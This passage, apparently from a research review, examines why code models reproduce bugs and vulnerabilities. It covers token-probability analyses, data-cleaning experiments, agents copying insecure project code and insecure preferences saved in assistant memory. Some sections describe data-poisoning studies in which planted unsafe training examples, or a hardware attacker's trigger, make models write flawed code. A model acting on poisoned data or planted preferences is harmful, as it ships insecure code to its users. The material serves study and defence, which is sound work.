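Models give the fix's least probable token a higher probability than the bug's about three quarters of the time, even when the training corpus contained the bug but not the fix. Yet the same models write the bug more often than the fix. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the model in a sense "knows" that the fix should be more probable, but that sampling produces the bug anyway.

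That reads too much into the lowest token probability, which is not the probability of writing the line. Before any adjustment for temperature, the chance of the whole line is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose the two versions have three tokens each:

| | Token probabilities | Lowest | Arithmetic mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.162 |
| Fix | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.120 |

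The fix scores higher than the bug when the two are compared by their lowest probability, but the model writes the bug 16% of the time and the fix 12%. The model contains no hidden information about the right answer that is lost in sampling.

Using the lowest probability as the measure also produces many ties, because it often belongs to a token before the change, where the two versions are still identical. The study seems to have left ties out. For Mellum-4B, among lines where the fix changed a number and the corpus had only the fix, the lowest probability separates 35 pairs and the geometric mean separates 118. The measure also penalises the longer version, which has more chances to include an improbable token. This may be why the fix scores higher more often when the corpus had only the bug (78%) than when it had only the fix (68%), the reverse of what memorisation would produce. For StarCoder2-7B,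 the fix was longer in 48% of the first group and 59% of the second.

The geometric mean, which is the product with a correction for length, is closer to what happens in generation:

$$\text{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

But even this measure slightly favours the fix when the corpus had neither version, and the models still wrote the bug more often in those cases. Length can explain part of the gap, because fixes are longer on average and the correction hides how much that lowers their probability. For example, a 10-token bug with a geometric mean token probability of 0.80 has a probability of $0.80^{10}$, or 10.7%, while a 14-token fix with a higher mean of 0.82 has a probability of only 6.2%. The two comparisons also weigh the pairs differently, because the likelihood scores count every pair equally, while generation counts only those predictable enough for the model to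 write one version exactly.

The arithmetic mean predicts what the model will write no better, but it does change with exposure. For StarCoder2-7B, the share of pairs in which it favours the fix falls from 60% when the corpus had only the fix to 38% when it had only the bug. Differences in length could again explain some of that drop, but the share also falls from 50% to 40% for SmolLM3, where the lengths hardly differ between the two groups. As with generation, exposure to only the bug affects the geometric mean more than exposure to only the fix. Compared with pairs that were entirely absent from the corpus, the fix's share is 12 or 13 points lower when the corpus had only the bug. When it had only the fix, the share is 5 points higher for StarCoder2-7B and 2 points lower for SmolLM3.

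Exposure matters most when the bug is a wrong number. When the corpus had only the fix, Mellum-4B favoured the fix in 87 pairs and the bug in 31, measured by geometric mean. When the corpus had only the bug, it favoured the fix in 56 pairs and the bug in 102. This is probably because the surrounding code often gives no clue to the right number, so the model relies mostly on what it has seen. When the bug was a wrong operator, such as a plus instead of a minus, the models favoured the fix whichever version had been in the corpus. For one small category, which includes missing "not" signs, they favoured the bug even when the corpus had only the fix (18 pairs to 5 for Mellum-4B, measured by lowest token probability).

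### Bugs the models had never seen

The models were still more likely to produce the bug than the fix when the corpus contained neither version, which suggests that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. Some of those bugs may have been in the corpus in a form that the filter couldn't detect, but that would have to be true of a great many of them to account for the result.

The models reproduced bugs least often when the corpus contained neither the bug nor its fix, which is also hard to explain by memorisation alone. They reproduced more bugs when the corpus contained only the fix, yet memorising a fix should not make a model more likely to write the bug. Lines that appear in the corpus are probably more conventional, which makes either version easier for a model to guess. The fairest test of memorisation therefore compares pairs where the corpus contained only the bug with pairs where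 it contained only the fix. The bug rate was still higher in the first group, so exposure to the bug does seem to have some effect of its own.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the remaining preference reflects how natural human errors look to a model. People wrote these bugs, and a model trained to continue code as people do will tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a person can easily repeat `p1` after writing `iterator1 = p1.getPathIterator(null)`.

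Older evidence points the other way. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, studied 8,296 bug-fixing commits in ten Java projects using a much simpler type of language model, which predicts each token from the few before it and from patterns in the nearby code. Buggy lines were less predictable than other lines, and became more predictable after programmers fixed them. Jesse and colleagues, however, found that Codex gave its completions about the same probability whether they matched bugs or fixes. But the comparison includes only completions that Codex wrote, so it leaves out every bug that was too improbable for it to write.

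The findings are compatible if most bugs look slightly odd and a minority look entirely normal. When the corpus had neither version, the geometric mean slightly favored the fix, which agrees with Ray and colleagues' finding about bugs on average. The bugs that models reproduce come from the normal-looking minority, and collections of real bugs contain far more such bugs than ordinary code does.

To see how strong this selection can be, let $s$ be the chance that a programmer makes a particular slip at a given place in the code. Imagine a model that imitates programmers perfectly and has memorised nothing, so that it also makes the slip with probability $s$. A place enters the collection only if somebody did slip there, which happens in proportion to $s$. At the collected places, the model's average chance of writing the bug is then

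$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}{\mathbb{E}[s]}$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.5% at 97% of places and 80% at the other 3%. The model then makes the slip 2.9% of the time over all code, but 67% of the time on the collected bugs, twice as often as it writes the fix. These numbers are invented and rather extreme, but a model can produce a two-to-one ratio this way without any memory of the bugs.

There are plausibly places in code where most programmers would make a mistake. The code before the buggy line may already reflect the misunderstanding that led to the bug, or may lack the information needed to write the line correctly. The bugs that remain in committed code also tend to be harder to spot, because programmers tend to fix mistakes that look wrong before committing them. Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that these bugs had also got past testing and perhaps code review.

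An experiment by Jesse and colleagues supports the idea that missing information is part of the problem. They put an automatically generated one-line comment above the code to be completed. When the comment was based on the fixed version, the largest Codex model wrote 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes, though such a comment partly reveals the fix. A comment based on the *buggy* version still lowered the model's ratio of bugs to fixes from 1.96 to 1.56. For the smaller PolyCoder models and for CodeGen, however, comments based on the buggy version raised the ratio.

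The bugs that Codex reproduced had taken programmers a median of 265 commits to fix, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the fix. Both explanations could account for this difference. A bug that survives longer has more time to spread into training data, but it also survives because people overlook it, which suggests that it looks like normal code. Only retraining on altered data could separate the two explanations, since sorting existing bugs by exposure can't.

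## Does flawed training code cause flawed output?

Many researchers assume that flawed training code causes flawed output, but much of the evidence is correlational. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* states that "the foundation of model insecurity lies in pretraining data", and a model that learns by matching its corpus can be expected to reproduce the corpus's flaws. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) examines code smells, which are signs of poor design that make a program harder to maintain. It finds that the smells in model-written code correlate strongly with those in human-written code, and concludes that the models' smells came from their training data. But a difficult task could lead both people and models to write long, tangled code, even if the models hadn't learned to do so from human code.

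*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on training data and generated code. Ten of them link vulnerable training code to insecure output, but those ten include two studies of how people work with coding assistants and one assessment of GitHub Copilot, whose training data is secret. The reviewers note that few studies change one property of the data while holding everything else fixed.

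### The same model with and without the flagged code

Improta and colleagues ran that kind of experiment, using the functions from The Stack that they had audited with the static analyser Semgrep. They fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a small open model already pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. The first copy trained on all 4.4 million functions, each paired with an English description and the function's opening line. The second trained on the same set without the roughly 6% that Semgrep had flagged or found to be invalid Python. Each copy went through its data once, with the same settings.

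Both models then wrote functions for the same 551,641 descriptions, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, and Semgrep checked the results.

| | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned on everything | Fine-tuned on the cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that Semgrep flagged | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Not valid Python | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

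Cleaning the data cut the share of flagged functions by 63%, with no clear loss of ability. HumanEval could miss a small loss, because one percentage point on it is fewer than two problems. But the fine-tuned models also performed alike across 551,641 cases, with each reproducing the original human function exactly in 11% of them.

The two models had the same starting point, prompts and settings, so the difference must come from the data or from chance variation between training runs. Improta and colleagues trained each version only once, so the size of that variation is unknown. They also didn't train a third model on a set with the same number of functions removed at random. Neither omission seems likely to explain a drop of this size.

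The paper reports an odds ratio of 6.37 and interprets it as six times higher odds of getting a low-quality function from the model trained on everything. This overstates the effect. The figure comes from McNemar's test, which compares the models prompt by prompt and ignores every prompt on which they agree. If $b$ is the number of prompts where only the full-data model's function was flagged, and $c$ the number where only the clean-data model's was, the ratio is

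$$\text{OR} = \frac{b}{c} = 6.37$$

The difference $b - c$ must equal the gap between the two totals, which is 3.69% of 551,641, or about 20,360. Solving the two equations gives the whole table:

| | Clean model flagged | Clean model not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Full model flagged** | 8,100 | 24,100 |
| **Full model not flagged** | 3,800 | 515,600 |

Cleaning removed the flags on three quarters of the prompts where the full-data model had produced one, but new flags appeared on 3,800 others. The ordinary odds ratio, calculated from 5.85% and 2.16%, is 2.8.

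### Security flaws fell by less

"Low-quality" covers everything that Semgrep flags, not only security flaws. The paper gives the total number of issues for each model and the percentage in each category, but doesn't multiply them. The products are:

| Issues in 551,641 functions | Pretrained only | Full data | Cleaned data | Full to cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 27,800 | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
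| Best practice | 28,600 | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Security | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,120 | 1,880 | 1,280 | −32% |
| All | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 | −69% |

Cleaning the training data reduced the total number of issues by 69%, but security issues fell by 45% and correctness issues by only 32%. The largest improvement was in untidy code, which does less damage than security and correctness flaws.

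The model fine-tuned on the full, uncleaned data wrote security issues about as often as they appeared in that data, as one would expect of a model that matches its corpus. Semgrep had flagged roughly 1% of the training functions for security, and the model wrote 0.9 security issues per 100 functions, though the comparison is loose because one function can have several issues. Fine-tuning on the full data hardly changed the number of security issues, perhaps because the pretraining corpus had a similar share of them.

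Even the 45% needs some care, as an example from the paper shows. When asked for a function that creates a hashed column from a vehicle's listing number, the full-data model used the hash function MD5, which Semgrep flags, while the clean-data model used the newer SHA-256. The change is real, but MD5 is dangerous mainly where somebody could gain from forging a match, which may well not be the case for a column of listing numbers. A count of flags still gives this case the same weight as a database query open to attack.

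### Why flaws remain after cleaning

The clean-data model still wrote code with about 2,760 security issues, although Semgrep had found none in its fine-tuning data. The most obvious source is pretraining. Improta and colleagues couldn't clean the 2 trillion tokens used there, and one pass through 4 million clean functions evidently did not undo their effect. The experiment therefore measures only what flawed *fine-tuning* code adds, and flawed code could have a larger effect over a model's whole training.

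Removing a flawed function also removes an example of the task it performs. If most functions that run text as code do so unsafely, a cleaned set will contain few functions that do it at all, and the model will have to rely on what it learned earlier. For a best-practice flaw such as opening a file without stating the text encoding, plenty of correct examples remain because so much code opens files. This difference could explain why security issues fell by less, though nobody has tested it.

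Some of a model's errors aren't copied from its training data. Semgrep found no invalid Python in the cleaned training set, yet 6.68% of the functions generated by the model trained on it were invalid, only slightly below the 7.13% from the full-data model. Invalid code made up only 0.84% of the full training set, so imitation can't explain most of these errors. The full-data model also often left the parentheses off method calls and wrote `if` statements whose two branches did the same thing, which Improta and colleagues rarely found in human code. Maintainability issues, mostly of these two kinds, rose from about 1 per 100 functions in the training data to nearly 9 in the output. Cleaning the data still reduced these issues by 71%, so a model may learn an error from examples even if it makes that error far more often than it appears in the training data.

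Semgrep was used both to clean the training data and to evaluate the output, so flaws it can't detect stayed in the data and are missing from the results. A model could learn to avoid Semgrep's 686 patterns and still write every other kind of flaw at the old rate. A different analyser, or better still a set of security tests, would show how far the improvement extends beyond those patterns. Until someone runs such a check, 45% is a fair estimate for the flaws that Semgrep detects but probably too optimistic for vulnerabilities in general.

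### A test with five prompts

Xia and Alalfi ran a similar comparison limited to security. They fine-tuned CodeT5, an older code model, once on all the CodeSearchNet functions they had audited with Bandit and once without the 6% that Bandit had flagged. According to their abstract, the model trained on the cleaned set produced fewer security issues.

That result depends on a single function. The researchers used five prompts, each for a task that programmers often get wrong, and submitted each one three times, but the repeats produced identical answers. Both models gave unusable answers to three of the prompts. Asked to run a shell command, for instance, the full-data model wrote a function that checked the same condition dozens of times and never ran anything. On a fourth prompt, reading stored data from a file, both models chose the safe JSON format. The models differed only on the fifth,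 which asked them to check whether a user exists in an SQL database. The full-data model pasted the name into the query, while the clean-data model used placeholders.

Even the safe answer needed repair because it kept repeating the placeholder condition. When two models differ on a single prompt, one has to do better, so this result would be unremarkable even if cleaning had no effect. Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak and list likely reasons for the poor output: they made only five passes through the data, used a quarter of the available dataset, and cut functions off at 1,024 characters. The study shows that the idea can be tried but provides almost no evidence that it works.

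### More flawed examples, more flawed output

If flawed training examples cause flawed output, adding more of them should produce more flaws. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, tested this as part of a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants flaws in training data. They trained three small models on sets of about 700 short Python examples, of which 0 to 40 were unsafe, and gave each model 100 descriptions of tasks where a flaw is likely. People checked every answer by hand, so the results don't depend on an analyser.

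When the training set had no unsafe examples, none of the models wrote vulnerable code. With 20 unsafe examples, about 3% of the set, the two pretrained models (CodeBERT and CodeT5+) wrote vulnerable code for 12% to 41% of the relevant descriptions, depending on the model and the type of flaw. A third model, which had no pretraining, did so for 6% to 9%. With 40 unsafe examples, just under 6% of the set, the rate reached 81% in the worst case. For the pretrained models, every five additional unsafe examples raised the rate by about five percentage points on average.

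The paper points out that 81% is more than thirteen times the share of planted examples. That comparison makes the models look more sensitive than they were, because most of the training examples had nothing to do with the flaw. For two of the three groups of flaws, the researchers had only 73 relevant examples per group, and they tested the models on 33 descriptions from each. If those descriptions came from the same 73 examples, 40 were left for training, which is also the largest number that the researchers made unsafe. When they made 40 unsafe, every relevant training example in these groups was therefore probably unsafe. When they made 20 unsafe, about half would have been, and the pretrained models wrote vulnerable code 27% to 36% of the time, somewhat less often than they had seen the flaw in the relevant examples.

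In the zero-dose test, a few hundred safe examples were enough to keep CodeBERT's and CodeT5+'s answers safe on 100 risky tasks, even though both models had already learned from public code. This result fits poorly with the flaws that persisted in Improta's clean-data model. Perhaps small models with a narrow task repeat their few hundred examples, which would also explain why they respond so strongly to unsafe ones. A model that has to write half a million different functions learns much less from any one of them.

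He and colleagues describe another planted-flaw study, on models that write hardware designs. The trained model reproduced the planted flaw when the prompt contained the attacker's trigger. Both studies show that a model can learn a flaw from its training examples. They weren't designed to measure how often this happens by accident, with the mixture of good and bad code that people publish.

### Larger models and pretraining

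The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating the experiments on larger models, though they studied code smells instead of vulnerabilities. They ran the analyser SonarQube on the roughly 450,000 Python functions in CodeSearchNet and found more than 200,000 smells. They had a language model rewrite the affected functions instead of deleting them. They then fine-tuned three models on the original and the rewritten data and had each write 1,000 functions.

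| Smells in 1,000 functions | Before fine-tuning | Original data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 126 | 154 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 137 | 167 | 34 |

Training on the original data made all three models slightly worse, while training on the cleaned data made them much better, with 61% to 83% fewer smells than the original data produced. Two thirds of the smells in the dataset were violations of naming conventions, which hardly matter for safety. Excluding these, the reductions are still 69%, 80% and 58%, so the effect is not limited to trivial smells or to a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

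Rewriting removes the flaw without deleting the task, which may be one reason for the large reductions. But it also left the cleaned functions partly in a language model's style, and the fine-tuned models may have picked up that style as a whole. Rewriting can also introduce bugs. On 50 projects with tests, 8.7% of the rewrites no longer passed. The models trained on the cleaned data still did better at filling in missing lines (88% correct against 79% for Qwen2.5-Coder, for example). As in the Semgrep experiment, the same analyser selected the code to clean and judged the result.

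Cleaning the training code doesn't always help. In the DataRecipe study, described by He and colleagues, fully redesigning the training data improved every model, but cleaning the code alone produced mixed results and no statistically significant overall gain.

All of this concerns fine-tuning. For pretraining, He and colleagues found one controlled comparison, which kept the model's design, the number of training tokens, the rest of the data and the settings the same. Removing code that failed to compile made the model's output more correct. This supports a causal effect during pretraining, when models learn most of what they know, but only for broken code, not for vulnerabilities. Vulnerable code compiles, so a compiler can't filter it out. A similar experiment on vulnerabilities would first need a reliable way to find them in a pretraining corpus.

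### Other causes of flawed output

Flawed training code is one of several causes of flawed output. A model may lack the skill to write the safe version, the user may not have asked for secure code, or the prompt may contain flawed code. None of these can explain the gap between Improta's two models, which received the same prompts and had nearly the same ability. They could explain some of the flaws that remained after the training data was cleaned, and they may matter more in everyday use than they did in the experiment.

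Lack of skill is the hardest cause to separate from the training data. *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that models can often name the security rule that applies to a piece of code, but are less reliable at explaining why breaking it creates a vulnerability. A model that can state that input should be validated, but can't explain what an attacker could do with that input, may add the wrong check. This gap can arise without any bad examples if the training data has too few good ones. *SecPI* (2026) fine-tuned models on different sets of programming tasks, with answers that a model had written under the same instructions to be secure. Models trained on stand-alone competition problems wrote less secure code than models trained on security-relevant tasks. Their code was also less functional, so the competition problems may just have been worse practice for ordinary programming.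 Still, the result suggests that removing flawed code will do little for a model that has seldom seen the safe version.

People's failure to ask for secure code seems to be a small part of the problem. In *Broken by Default* (2026), an explicit request for security lowered the rate of vulnerable code by only 4 percentage points on average. In *SecureForge* (2026), more than 13% of the output from leading models was still vulnerable even when the prompt included the analyser's guidelines.

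*Broken by Default* takes models' failure to avoid flaws when asked as a sign that the flaws come from the training data. Its main example is C code that calculates how much memory to reserve. If the result exceeds the largest number the computer can store, it wraps around to a small one, and the program reserves too little memory. Public C code rarely checks for this, and the models left out the check even when the prompt told them to include it. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by varying the training data, and a model that didn't understand the problem would fail in the same way.

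Another result from *Broken by Default* suggests that ignorance isn't the whole explanation. Five models reviewed their own vulnerable code and detected the flaw in 70 of 89 cases. One model detected all 17 of its own flaws, which could reflect real knowledge or a tendency to call everything unsafe. A false alarm rate would make the figure easier to interpret. If most of the detections are genuine, these models can often recognize the flaws they write, which looks more like an insecure habit than a lack of skill.

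A model can produce flawed code even when the code in its prompt is safe. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) studied assistants that look up existing code and add it to the prompt. When the retrieved code was safe, Code Llama 13B still produced the weakness in question in 25 of 85 cases (29%), far less often than when the retrieved code was flawed. Those 25 flaws must have come from the model's training or its own mistakes.

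Training on text unrelated to code can also make a model's code less secure. *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary text increased vulnerabilities in the models' code by an average of 27.3% for Llama models and 9.5% for Qwen models, even where the code still worked. The increase was larger when the text was toxic. The models can't have learned the extra flaws from the new data, since it contained no code. The fine-tuning may have weakened safer habits from earlier training and allowed older, unsafe ones to reappear. If so, the flawed code in the original corpus would still be part of the cause.

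## Do models copy flaws from the code they are given?

Experiments on context copying, in which a model imitates flawed code in its prompt, keep the model and the task the same and change only the surrounding code, whereas the cleaning experiments kept the prompts the same and changed the training data.

### Buggy examples in the prompt

In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote worse code when the examples in its prompt were buggy than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. They took the examples from 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a solution to each with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count. The examples never included the problem Codex had to solve, so it couldn't simply copy a wrong answer.

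Instructing Codex in a comment to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples in the prompt than with correct ones.

Chen and colleagues called this misalignment. By their definition, a model is misaligned if it could give the answer the user prefers, and could tell which answer that is, but gives another. Codex could write better code, because it did so when given correct examples. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker. The researchers assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code, but they didn't test this.

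One objection is that the model did worse only because the buggy prompts were so unusual. Chen and colleagues replied that GitHub contains plenty of poor code and that they had chosen bugs that should be common there. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't test the objection. The effect of model size seems to support them, since unusual prompts should affect larger models less. But small models' scores also had less room to fall. A 300-million-parameter Codex solves about 13% of HumanEval on the first attempt and the 12-billion-parameter version about 29%, so bad examples could lower the small model's score by at most about 13 points.

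Imitation is what the training objective would lead one to expect. Take the database lookup again, with 30% of the corpus pasting the name into the query. Suppose that half of all projects paste it in 55% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A model that matches this corpus will use the earlier queries in a file to work out which kind of project it is in:

| Earlier queries in the file | Chance that the next one is pasted |
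|---|---|
| Three safe | 10% |
| One safe | 21% |
| None | 30% |
| One pasted | 51% |
| Three pasted | 55% |

These completions accurately predict what the project's programmers would write, but they are unsafe. The model copies the flaw from the prompt because it learned in training to imitate the surrounding code. Removing some of the pasted queries from the training data wouldn't remove that tendency as long as the code within each project is consistent. The example also implies that safe code in the prompt should make a model's output safer.

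Codex also wrote insecure code when the prompt contained no flawed example. When Chen and colleagues asked it to set up encryption, it often used keys that were too short or a mode that experts advise against. Larger models were not clearly better at this.

### Web applications with insecure neighbours

Today's coding agents choose which files in a project to read, so flawed code can enter the prompt without anyone putting it there. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using recent models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and 5.5), OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) and Z.ai (GLM 5.3).

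In their first experiment, agents wrote 24 small web applications in each of four frameworks, 96 tasks in all. The project already contained up to five finished neighbouring applications, which the new one didn't depend on. The researchers had prepared a secure and an insecure version of each neighbour, both of which worked. A new application counted as a success only if it passed all the functional tests and withstood all the attacks in the security tests. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the same task in a project with no neighbours. Four of the figures can be calculated from the others.

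| | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The gap is better established than the loss. Each agent attempted each task three times, for a total of 288 attempts per condition. If about half succeed and the attempts are independent, the standard error of a difference is about 4 points for one model and 2.4 points for the average of three. The average loss of 3.4 points could therefore be chance, but the average gap of 7.8 points is more than three times its standard error. The evidence for the gap is also stronger because all three models moved in the same direction, and because five neighbours had a larger effect than one when the prompt told agents to follow the existing style.

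The neighbours' flaws made little consistent difference when they were of types that the new application couldn't have. When the researchers put only one type of flaw in the neighbours, mostly that type became more common in the new code. The largest increases were for poorly protected passwords (CWE-522), access to files outside the intended folder (CWE-22) and web pages that run a visitor's input as code (CWE-79).

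So these agents seem to copy particular practices from a project, rather than write worse code throughout because the project's code is careless. Codex seems to have written worse code more generally, since its buggy examples had nothing to do with the problem it was solving. The later training that turns a base model into an assistant may explain the difference, but one experiment also measured bugs while the other measured vulnerabilities.

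### Filling gaps in real C and C++ projects

The second experiment used five established open-source projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the document software Ghostscript. Sun and colleagues started from known memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write outside the memory it should use. They cut out the code around each flaw and asked the agent to fill the gap from a short description that didn't mention the security requirement. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safety checks and one where it didn't. An answer succeeded if the project compiled and didn't crash on an input known to trigger the flaw.

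One task came from OpenSC, which is software for smart cards. The missing code had to add two bytes to a file path stored in a fixed amount of space. A neighbouring file did the same for another type of card, and in the secure version of the project it began like this:

```c
*p = profile->df_info->file->path;
if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2) {   // is there room for two more bytes?
    ...
    return SC_ERROR_INTERNAL;
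}
```

GPT-5.6 Sol found the neighbouring file in both versions and reused its logic. When the file included the check, the model wrote that it was "applying that block verbatim", and the result was safe. When the file lacked the check, the model's code lacked it too, and the program crashed. The safe result is therefore not evidence that the model understood why the check was there.

All five models did worse when the similar code was insecure. Their success rates fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average drop of 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. Each model made 100 attempts per version, so chance can't explain differences of this size, though 20 tasks from five projects are a narrow sample. The researchers also chose tasks that had similar code elsewhere in the project, and many tasks don't. The success measure was lenient, because code that compiled but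 did the wrong thing could pass, as could code with a different flaw.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger here than for the web applications because agents had to read the surrounding code to do the task, whereas reading the neighbouring web applications was optional.

Some of the models may also have learned the original code in training, since all five projects are public. GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering it in 64% of its reasoning transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch it in half of its attempts, but the test environment had no network access. Any such memory would be the same for both versions of a task, so it can't explain the gap. If the models did remember the repaired code, the insecure code they were given often influenced them more.

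### Telling agents how to treat existing code

Sun and colleagues repeated both experiments with an extra sentence or two in the prompt. An instruction to follow the project's structure and code style made the agents copy more. In the C and C++ tasks, it widened the gap between secure and insecure projects to 39–55 points. In the web applications, GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours rose from 4.5 to 9 points, but all three models also gained more from secure ones.

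In the web tasks, a warning to be careful with existing code and not bring in its bugs returned Claude Opus 5 to the level it reached with no neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat, and left GPT-5.6 Sol where it had been without any instruction. The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours for all three, compared with the instruction to follow the style. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code of every kind, without getting better at telling good code from bad.

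A general reminder to follow security best practices substantially raised the success rate for web applications. When agents were following the existing style, insecure surrounding code still lowered the rate somewhat, while secure code raised it little or not at all. In the C and C++ tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol with this reminder succeeded every time in the secure projects but only 68% of the time in the insecure ones. Across all five models, gaps of 11 to 32 points between secure and insecure projects remained with either the warning or the reminder. The warning narrowed the gap more than the reminder did for the two OpenAI models, but less for the other three.

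### Recognising the flaw afterwards

The agents could often find the flaw they had just written. Sun and colleagues took three models' flawed answers from the insecure C and C++ projects and continued each conversation in two separate ways. In one, they asked the agent to review its code for bugs. In the other, they asked why it had written the code that way.

| | Named the flaw when asked to review | Said it had followed similar flawed code | Warned the user without being asked |
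|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

On average, the agents named the flaw in 69.9% of cases and attributed their choice to other code in 76.5%. The samples are small, with at most 60 answers per model, and the percentages for GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra are consistent with 33 flawed answers each. But a review counted only if it identified the specific flaw, so vague remarks that something might be unsafe can't have inflated the result.

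The explanations are weaker evidence than the reviews, because a model's account of its own choices may be a plausible story made up afterwards. Here the experiment supports the account, since changing only the similar code changed the answers. In the reviews, the model could usually identify the flaw when asked to look for one, but it had not applied that knowledge while writing. This suggests that lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem.

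Sun and colleagues worry about a cycle in which each flaw accepted into a project leads the model to write another like it. Their experiments cover a single step of this cycle, so they don't show how quickly a project would get worse, or whether human review and later fixes would keep up.

### An experiment that found no effect

The 2025 review *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* includes an experiment that seems to contradict all this. It used 200 real C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities, along with the repaired version of each. The vulnerabilities covered 75 CWE types. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received either the vulnerable or the repaired function and then wrote a new one. A language model judged whether the new function had the same type of flaw.

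The judge found the flaw in 48.7% of functions written after a vulnerable example and 45.4% of those written after a repaired one. The differences for individual models ranged from 1 to 5.5 points, and none was statistically significant. *SoK* concludes that models don't pick up vulnerabilities from a single example in the prompt.

With 200 functions in each group, the standard error for one model is about 5 points, so the experiment would usually miss an effect smaller than 10 points. All six differences were in the direction that copying would produce. Pooling the models and treating every answer as independent gives a difference of 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 7. That interval rules out an effect as large as the 35 points in the C and C++ projects, but a small effect remains quite possible, perhaps nearly as large as the 7.8-point gap for web applications.

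The task explains part of the remaining difference. The main prompt asked for a function that solved a different problem in a different domain without copying the example's logic. A missing length check in code that reads images may have no counterpart in such a function. Sun and colleagues also found little effect when the surrounding flaws didn't apply to the new task. But the task can't explain the whole difference, because *SoK* reports consistent results for other prompts, including one that told the model to use exactly the same coding patterns and validate input in the same way.

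Measurement may explain more. Suppose the judge flags a share $s$ of the functions that have the flaw and a share $f$ of those that don't. Then

$$\text{measured gap} = (s - f) \times \text{true gap}$$

A hypothetical judge that catches 70% of flaws and wrongly flags 30% of sound functions would shrink a true gap of 35 points to 14, and one of 8 points to about 3. There are reasons to doubt the actual judge. It reported the flaw in nearly half of the functions even when the example had been repaired, which is a lot for new functions checked for one particular type of flaw. In a separate test in *SoK*, the same six models scored only 0.61 to 0.66 (1 is perfect) at detecting vulnerable functions from the same collection. Checking whether a program crashes on a known input leaves much less room for error than relying on such a judge.

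The models differ too, but their age probably doesn't explain the results, since the newer ones copied more. It probably matters more that an agent working in a real project has good reason to match the code around it, while a model that sees one isolated function doesn't. Earlier research that Sun and colleagues cite also found that a secure or vulnerable example function in the prompt changed how secure GitHub Copilot's completions were. The evidence suggests that models copy flaws when the existing code does nearly the same job as the new code, and do so little or not at all when it doesn't.

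### Insecure preferences saved in memory

Flaws can also come from an earlier conversation. Some assistants have a long-term memory that saves a user's preferences and retrieves them in later conversations, without changing the model's weights. A programmer who once asked for a shortcut to make debugging easier may get the same shortcut months later.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, tested this with ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok on 194 programming tasks in five languages. For each task, they had the assistant remember a relevant insecure preference, such as an outdated hash function, and then requested the code in a new conversation. The rate of vulnerable code rose for every assistant in every language, by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. Qwen had both the smallest increase, in Python, and the largest, in Go, where its rate went from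 48.5% to 98.8%. (These rates average the chances of getting at least one vulnerable program in one, two and three attempts.)

In the Python tasks, the saved preferences increased the number of CWE types in the output from 31 to between 36 and 39. Many of the new types concerned encryption and secure connections, which the assistants had handled safely without the preferences. This shows that text supplied to a model can override safe coding practices it learned in training. It isn't strictly context copying, though, because the assistant is following a stated wish and not imitating code.

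For ChatGPT and Gemini, the researchers also compared a saved preference with the same preference stated in the prompt. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of all answers that were vulnerable and had no warning.

| Python tasks | Vulnerable | Vulnerable answers with a warning | Vulnerable, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no preference | 53.0% | 22.0% | 41% |
| ChatGPT, saved in memory | 64.0% | 27.6% | 46% |
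| ChatGPT, stated in the prompt | 61.3% | 67.4% | 20% |
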